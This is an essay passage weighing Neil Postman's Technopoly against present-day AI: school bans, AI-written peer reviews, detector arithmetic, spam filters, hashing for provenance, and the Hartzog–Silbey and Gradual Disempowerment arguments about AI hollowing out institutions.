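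### Schools and scholarly publishing

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted generative AI, Education Week reported. New York City banned elementary and middle school students from using it, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. These restrictions are the kind of filter Postman admired. They are the opposite of the Irish policy that Girdham complains about, so school authorities disagree about what AI is for.

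The bans show that officials were worried, but they do not measure how much machine-written work pupils were handing in. They are also hard to enforce on homework. A teacher can watch a pupil write an essay in class, but at home the pupil may have access to a chatbot, and a parent may see nothing wrong with using it.

Postman does not list scholarly journals among his institutions, but they filter in the same way, by asking experts to decide which papers deserve attention. AI now writes some of those experts' reviews. In November 2025 *Nature* reported that Pangram Labs, which also supplied Shah and Levy's detector, had examined the papers and reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference. The company judged that AI had written 21% of the reviews entirely, but only 1% of the papers. If that is right, reviewers handed all of their writing to AI more often than authors did.

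Using AI to help write a paper is often harmless. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated, from a sudden rise in the use of words such as "delves", that scientists had used AI on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Many scientists have to publish in English as a second language, and as Schneier notes, only the better-funded could previously pay someone to fix their prose. A rule against all AI text would also keep out good research.

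Some institutions have instead limited how much they accept. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health capped applications at six a year for each lead researcher, after one submitted more than 40 in a single round. The preprint server that most computer scientists use stopped accepting survey articles and opinion papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. Neither rule requires anyone to work out whether a machine wrote the text. The cap restores a limit that the effort of writing used to impose. The preprint rule is less satisfactory, since it passes the screening to journal and conference reviewers, who are already short of time.

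### Going around the filter

Information can also go around an institution whose filter still works. Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, calls this the "bypass effect". Local newspapers and public intellectuals once strongly influenced what a community discussed and considered unacceptable. Social media let people bypass them, but much of what circulated there still came from traditional media. Abiri argues that generative AI also shifts content production to a few global companies, whose systems have little information about local customs.

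Parents can keep secrets from their children, as Postman wanted, only if they know what their children are watching. Weedon and colleagues cite a *New York Times* investigation of more than 1,000 short videos that YouTube recommended to young children. It found that YouTube was heavily promoting AI-generated videos. One channel, Jo Jo Funland, has put out up to 50 videos a day. Toddlers rarely search for anything, so these videos reach them through autoplay, and a parent who approved the first video may never see the ones that follow.

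The evidence on political parties is more about what they send out than what their supporters believe. In March 2026, Quebec's National Assembly unanimously called on its parties to follow a voluntary code. The code asks them to label AI content and avoid deepfakes, but a party that breaks it risks only bad publicity.

Abiri's account needs qualifying, as he partly acknowledges, because AI companies filter heavily. They control what their systems write and what the user sees, so they can enforce their rules more thoroughly than a social network can. A chatbot's answer also leaves out nearly everything written on the subject, which makes it a powerful control on information.

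Chatbot users can't see what an answer left out. *AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) compares chatbots with encyclopedias, whose editors also decided what to omit. Readers of Diderot's encyclopedia could find out who had made those decisions and argue with them. A chatbot's answer reflects patterns in a vast body of text and has no contributor to argue with. This is a serious defect if courts filter well partly because the losing side can appeal.

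### Can AI detectors keep up?

AI detectors are an obvious candidate for the loop Postman describes, in which technical controls on information add to the problem. The detector OpenAI released in January 2023 caught only 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and the company withdrew it within six months. Detectors have improved since then, but even a good one can leave an institution with too much to read.

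The editors of a hypothetical magazine can read 100 stories a week. They used to receive 100, all written by people, but now they also receive 400 written by machines. They buy a detector that catches 90% of the machine-written stories and wrongly rejects 2% of the human ones. It lets through 40 machine-written stories and 98 human ones, and those 138 are still more than the editors can read. To stay within their limit, they would need a detector that caught 99.5% of the machine-written stories.

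The detector is still well worth having. Editors who picked 100 of the 500 stories at random would read about 20 by people, compared with about 71 if they picked from the stories the detector let through. It removed 362 stories and may have added only a complaint or two from the two human authors it wrongly rejected, so it doesn't feed the loop in the way Postman describes.

It may do so indirectly, because the senders can respond. If they reword the 360 stories the detector caught and send them again, and it again catches 90%, another 36 get through. If they double their output to 800 a week, the number of human stories the editors read drops to about 55. Schneier calls such contests arms races. He expects institutions to need AI tools of their own, though he thinks the defence will never win outright. A companion essay, *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), adds that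 the big AI companies profit whichever side is ahead. This gives them a reason to keep the loop going, and Postman's version of the loop includes no such party.

A detector's mistakes also matter more at a school than at a magazine. If a magazine wrongly rejects a story, the writer can send it to another. A school that ran the same detector on 1,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about 20 pupils of cheating, and those pupils can't take their essays to another school.

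### Spam filters and trusted outlets

Spam filtering is the best evidence against Postman's pessimism about technical cures. In *AI Slop and Human Play*, Virginia Postrel recalls that around 2000, spam threatened to make email nearly useless. Email services now have built-in Bayesian filters, which learn from past messages which words are more common in junk and use them to estimate how likely a new message is to be junk. Postrel says spam is now rarely a problem, and she suspects that AI agents will make slop similarly manageable.

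Spam filters are a counterexample to the claim that technical controls on information must make matters worse. They are purely technical, and although spammers keep changing their methods, the filters have kept email usable and saved people far more attention than they have required.

Slop will probably be harder to filter than spam, however. Most people agree about what counts as spam, and it usually has to include a link or an offer, which makes it easier to detect. Slop may include neither, because the people who post it may only want a few seconds of attention. Weedon and colleagues report that when Chantal Shaib and colleagues asked professional editors to identify slop, the editors' judgments were partly subjective, and existing automated tools could not reliably reproduce them. Filters also don't seem to have kept slop out of Postrel's own inbox. She begins her essay by complaining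 about all the AI-written emails from people who want to promote her book.

The economist Joshua Gans is less hopeful about technical filters. He argues that spreading falsehoods widely is rarely worthwhile when communication is expensive, so cheaper communication helps bad information more than good. Filters cleaned up email but have worked less well against spam phone calls, and he expects AI to become good enough to fool them. That leaves the older solution of choosing trusted outlets, which is how readers have dealt with fake news for centuries. These outlets do the sorting for their readers and lose business if they do it badly.

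This is close to Postman's view that people need institutions to tell them what deserves attention, although Gans argues from economics and relies on an outlet's fear of losing customers, not on a shared theory of its purpose. Gans also thinks the institutions now need technical help, because AI can imitate a trusted source. He proposes that publishers record a hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. A reader could then check whether a picture came from the *New York Times*.

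Such a check can show only that the *Times* published a picture, not that the picture is honest, and even shrinking the image would change the code. But it compares a file with a record, whereas an AI detector guesses who made it. As AI writing improves, guesses will become unreliable sooner than records will. For the same reason, courts, which can look up a cited case, can deal with invented precedents more easily than schools can deal with AI-written essays. This suggests that Postman was too quick to treat institutions and technical controls as opposites, since the *Times* still decides what is worth printing and a hash helps readers check what it printed.

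Filtering by reputation has its own drawback, because it shuts out people who don't have one yet. Schneier expects that outlets which want only human writing will have to limit themselves to authors they trust. The invented magazine could do this now, and its editors would have time to read everything it received, but they would never see a brilliant first story by someone they had not heard of.

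## Does the failure of these filters mean a loss of societal control?

The claim that society is losing control of its technology could mean that institutions no longer control information, that society no longer chooses what its technology is for, or that people can no longer make AI systems follow instructions. These are separate claims. For example, the Soviet Union censored its newspapers and still lost control of a reactor at Chernobyl. A school can decide what computers are for in its classrooms even if its pupils spend hours looking at AI slop at home.

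Postman argues in chapter 5 that institutions have lost control of information, and infers that American society has lost control of its purposes. He never claims that people will be unable to direct their machines.

### From information to purpose

Postman writes on page 72 that a society's social purpose breaks down when it can no longer control its supply of information. This happens because bureaucrats, experts and tests take over from weakened institutions, and every problem becomes a problem of efficiency (page 86). Efficiency becomes the purpose of a hospital or a school without anyone deciding that it should, because no other purpose has enough support.

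This inference also requires the premise that a society can choose purposes for its technology only through the shared theories it uses to sort information. Without that premise, people could be confused by most of what they read and still agree on what to do about a particular machine.

American history suggests that a society can control its technology even when these filters fail. CFCs were cheap, efficient chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, but they damaged the ozone layer. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, and in 1987 it joined other governments in agreeing to cut production. By Postman's account the country was already a technopoly, yet Americans did not need a common religion or curriculum to decide that preventing skin cancer mattered more than having better spray cans. More information also helped them, since British scientists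 had reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985.

Postman could reply that this was an easy case, because an efficiency expert also wants to prevent cancer. A technology that changes how people think or treat each other is harder to judge. But since December 2025 Australia has required the large social media platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The law may not work well, but it shows a country with far more information than the America of 1992 deciding who should use a very popular technology. Postman mentions the environmental movement and possible legal limits on computers as signs that people were beginning to treat technopoly as a problem for the law to address (page 185).

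The claim that failed filters mean a loss of societal control is too strong, but it is plausible that people who can't agree on which information matters will take longer to agree on what to do. Australia, for example, acted on social media two decades after Facebook began.

### Computers and responsibility

In chapter 7, Postman denies that a machine could ever understand anything. He mocks the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky for suggesting that people would be lucky if intelligent machines kept them as pets. He is equally scornful of John McCarthy, who invented the term "artificial intelligence" and credited his thermostat with three beliefs: that it was too hot, too cold, or just right. Postman's example of what computers really do is ELIZA, an early program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that turned a user's statements into questions, as some therapists do. ELIZA could ask a woman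 why she was worried about her mother without knowing what the question meant. (Postman adds that this may be true of some therapists.)

Postman feared that people would act as if machines had a will of their own, not that machines, which have none, would rebel. He calls acting this way an "agentic shift", a term he takes from Stanley Milgram, the psychologist who found that many volunteers would give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks if an experimenter told them to. Milgram's volunteers passed responsibility to a person in authority. Postman thinks people also pass it to computers, as when a bank clerk says that "the computers are down" and implies that nobody at the bank is to blame. When this happens, he writes, "we have relinquished control" (page 114). He admits that he occasionally resorted to "the computer shows" himself as a university administrator, and that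 nobody had yet replied "garbage in, garbage out".

The British Post Office later provided a much worse example. From 1999 it prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches because its faulty accounting software, Horizon, showed money missing. The Post Office always had the power to check Horizon, correct it or switch it off. But its managers trusted Horizon's figures over the word of the people who ran the branches, and so did the courts, which Postman considered the healthiest of the institutions he discussed.

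AI has become far more capable than Postman expected, but his argument about responsibility doesn't depend on whether machines understand anything. Greater capability makes his advice harder to follow, because he treats deferring to computers as gullible, when it may now be sensible. Suppose software correctly judges whether a scan shows a tumour 98% of the time, and a doctor 95% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the software will be right in about 72% of the cases where they disagree. A doctor who wants the best result for each patient should usually defer to the software, but one who always defers is no longer making the decision. Telling that doctor to be more sceptical would harm patients. It would be better to make someone answerable for how the hospital chooses and checks its software.

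### Do Postman's remedies fit the problem?

Postman offers one remedy for individuals and one for schools, but calls them a response, "hardly a solution". He says the individual should become a "loving resistance fighter" (pages 182 to 185). Such people remember what was admirable in American history, ignore a poll unless they know what the pollsters asked, refuse to make efficiency the main goal of human relations, and continue to see every technology as slightly strange.

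This is decent advice, but it can't repair an institution. A voter can ignore polls that her congressman still reads, and if she refuses to use a chatbot, an employer can still use one to sort job applications, including hers. Chapter 5 also argues that people need institutions to sort information for them, but the resistance fighter has to do much of the sorting alone.

The new curriculum is a better fit, because it would replace the theory that Postman says schools have lost. His proposed theme is "the ascent of humanity", which he adapts from Jacob Bronowski's book *The Ascent of Man*. Teachers would present every subject as history, so pupils would learn about the atom together with Democritus, the ancient Greek who argued that atoms existed. Schools would add courses in the philosophy of science, the history of technology, comparative religion and semantics, the study of how words convey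 meaning. They would also favour the art of the past, and Postman sees no excuse for a school to sponsor a rock concert when its pupils have not heard Mozart.

Postman's curriculum depends on schools, but the school is one of the institutions whose failure he has just described. People would need a good deal of agreement to adopt it, and Chapter 5 says they no longer agree on what counts as legitimate knowledge. Postman knows that he is on "shaky ground", and on the last page he says he has no illusion that the programme could stop technopoly. He chooses schools because Americans constantly criticize and modify them. This is a good reason, but Americans also criticize and modify their laws, to which he gives only a few lines. A law is a better response to an institution's failure than personal resistance, because it also binds people who don't want to resist.

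In *Smash the Technopoly!*, the philosopher Nicholas Smyth reads Postman as saying that people can reclaim control of their technology. Chapter 11 supports this reading, since Postman insists there that no technology is inevitable and that each one requires "scrutiny, criticism, and control". When he says in Chapter 5 that the effort to find direction is "mostly doomed to failure", he is talking about the effort to get direction from technology itself. Postman did think people could regain control, but his remedies are too weak to achieve it.

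### Hollowed-out institutions

In Postman's account, too much information coming in from outside damages institutions. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) describes damage that starts inside, when an institution's members hand their work to AI. Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", by which they mean the rule of law, universities, the free press and democratic life. Their January 2026 draft does not mention Postman. It uses the phrase "information glut" about the internet, but its three central harms are different from the one he describes.

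The first harm is to expertise. When AI does the work, staff get less practice, and newcomers have fewer chances to learn from the people they replace. Postman had a similar worry about pilots, and quoted an airline manager who feared that automation would leave them less creative in an emergency (page 121). Hartzog and Silbey go further and argue that the institution loses whether or not the AI is right, because people lose skill when it is right and have to find and repair its mistakes when it is wrong.

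That argument goes too far. Hartzog and Silbey themselves say that a hospital's purpose is to treat patients. If software finds more tumours, anyone who calls the hospital worse off has to weigh that benefit against the doctors' loss of skill. The loss could be serious, especially if the software breaks down or a new disease appears.

They also argue that AI short-circuits decisions, and their case here is much stronger. They imagine a taxpayer who receives a bill for $100,000 because the tax authority's AI system has found unpaid taxes. Officials can't explain how the system reached the figure, but they assume it is unbiased and makes no errors. The taxpayer can't challenge reasoning that nobody can state, and other people can't tell whether they will get a similar bill. If courts filter information well partly because the losing side can appeal, a decision without reasons removes one of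 the courts' main ways of finding mistakes.

Hartzog and Silbey also think that AI will not stand up to its superiors. They contrast it with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a false alarm. They worry that an institution staffed by AI would have nobody willing to disobey, whereas people who fear losing control of AI systems usually worry that the systems will disobey.

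The third harm they describe is isolation. People who turn to a chatbot instead of a colleague have fewer chances to build trust or learn to handle disagreement. They cite a study of "workslop", AI-generated work that makes more work for whoever receives it. Among recipients, 54% saw the sender as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy. This is weak evidence about AI, since anyone who passes on shoddy work will annoy the people who have to fix it. The study is also mildly reassuring about Postman's agentic shift, because recipients thought less of their colleague and did not simply blame the software.

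Hartzog and Silbey reject voluntary ethics principles and reliance on individual consent, and call for firm legal rules. Such rules suit an institutional problem better than Postman's individual resistance fighter does. But the practices they propose banning are facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data, and those bans would do little for a university whose students have stopped writing their own essays. A rule that fitted their argument would, for example, bar courts from imposing a sentence unless a judge can explain it without referring to a computer's recommendation.

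### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied in January 2026 that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. In his abstract, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints, he says they seem to have in mind ideal institutions, with transparent courts and universities devoted to free inquiry. Real institutions often fall short of that, and AI might repair some of their faults. For example, someone who can't afford a lawyer must choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all.

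Perlman is right about the comparison, and his point also applies to Postman, who rarely judges past institutions by how they treated the people they excluded. But it doesn't show that AI is harmless, because AI could still make a bad institution worse.

Perlman disclosed that the AI system Claude had been "exceptionally helpful in drafting the text", but said he had come up with nearly all the points himself. Paul Horwitz jokes about this in a review of both articles for Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work. Still, Perlman published the argument under his own name and can be asked to defend it, so he remains responsible for it even though he used AI.

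Horwitz finds Perlman's question somewhat beside the point, because Hartzog and Silbey are warning of a catastrophe, not weighing ordinary harms and benefits. He suggests instead that AI may only be speeding up a decline that began without it. In 2020, reporters at the *New York Times* protested against James Bennet, the editor of the opinion pages, though they had no authority over those pages. The publisher gave way and Bennet lost his job. Horwitz sees this as a collapse of the roles and hierarchy that Hartzog and Silbey want to protect, and it happened more than two years before ChatGPT. If he is right, removing AI from an institution would not restore its members' commitment to it.

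### Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a more extreme kind of hollowing out in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a ruler whose soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd has a reason to keep the crowd content. If AI can do all this work more cheaply, institutions will need people less and have less reason to look after them. Competition makes it hard to keep relying on people, because a company that keeps its staff out of loyalty may lose to one that replaces them. Losses in one area also lead to losses in another, as when companies that no longer need workers use their profits to influence the law.

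People could lose control of what AI systems are used for even if every system follows its instructions. A thousand managers could each tell a system to cut costs, get the savings, and together produce an economy none of them chose, in which most people have no bargaining power.

An obvious objection is that people could still vote for a government that taxed AI companies and shared out the money, and could use AI to work out which candidates would do it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that formal rights would keep their force once the state no longer depended on its citizens. Oil states are the nearest precedent, and their record is mixed. The Gulf monarchies live largely on oil and gas and give their citizens little say. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. It is only a partial test, because it still needs its citizens' work, but it suggests that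 institutions that are strong before the money arrives have a good chance of surviving it.

These fears are far from Postman's, as the example of a court shows. In his account, the court receives more information than the judges can sort. In Hartzog and Silbey's, the judges remain but sign whatever the software recommends. Kulveit and colleagues fear a future in which the court could run smoothly without judges, and people with power would have little reason to care whether the public thought its decisions were just.

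A flood can lead to hollowing out, or make it worse, when an institution uses AI to cope with the volume. A court with too many complaints, for example, may buy AI to read them. Postman anticipates this step when he says that overwhelmed institutions fall back on technical means. A spam filter does little damage because it mostly discards messages that nobody wants. But if a magazine's editors also let AI choose the stories, they solve their volume problem by giving up the judgment that readers were paying for.

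A society could also hand over control deliberately. Hartzog and Silbey quote the historian Jill Lepore on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who mused to the podcaster Joe Rogan about an AI president that could talk to every person on Earth and learn their preferences. Lepore objects that a company would own the machine and that the people would have no say over its rules. A court could give up control without anyone proposing it. If every judge follows software that recommends sentences, the software sets sentencing policy, even though it only completes a task in each case.
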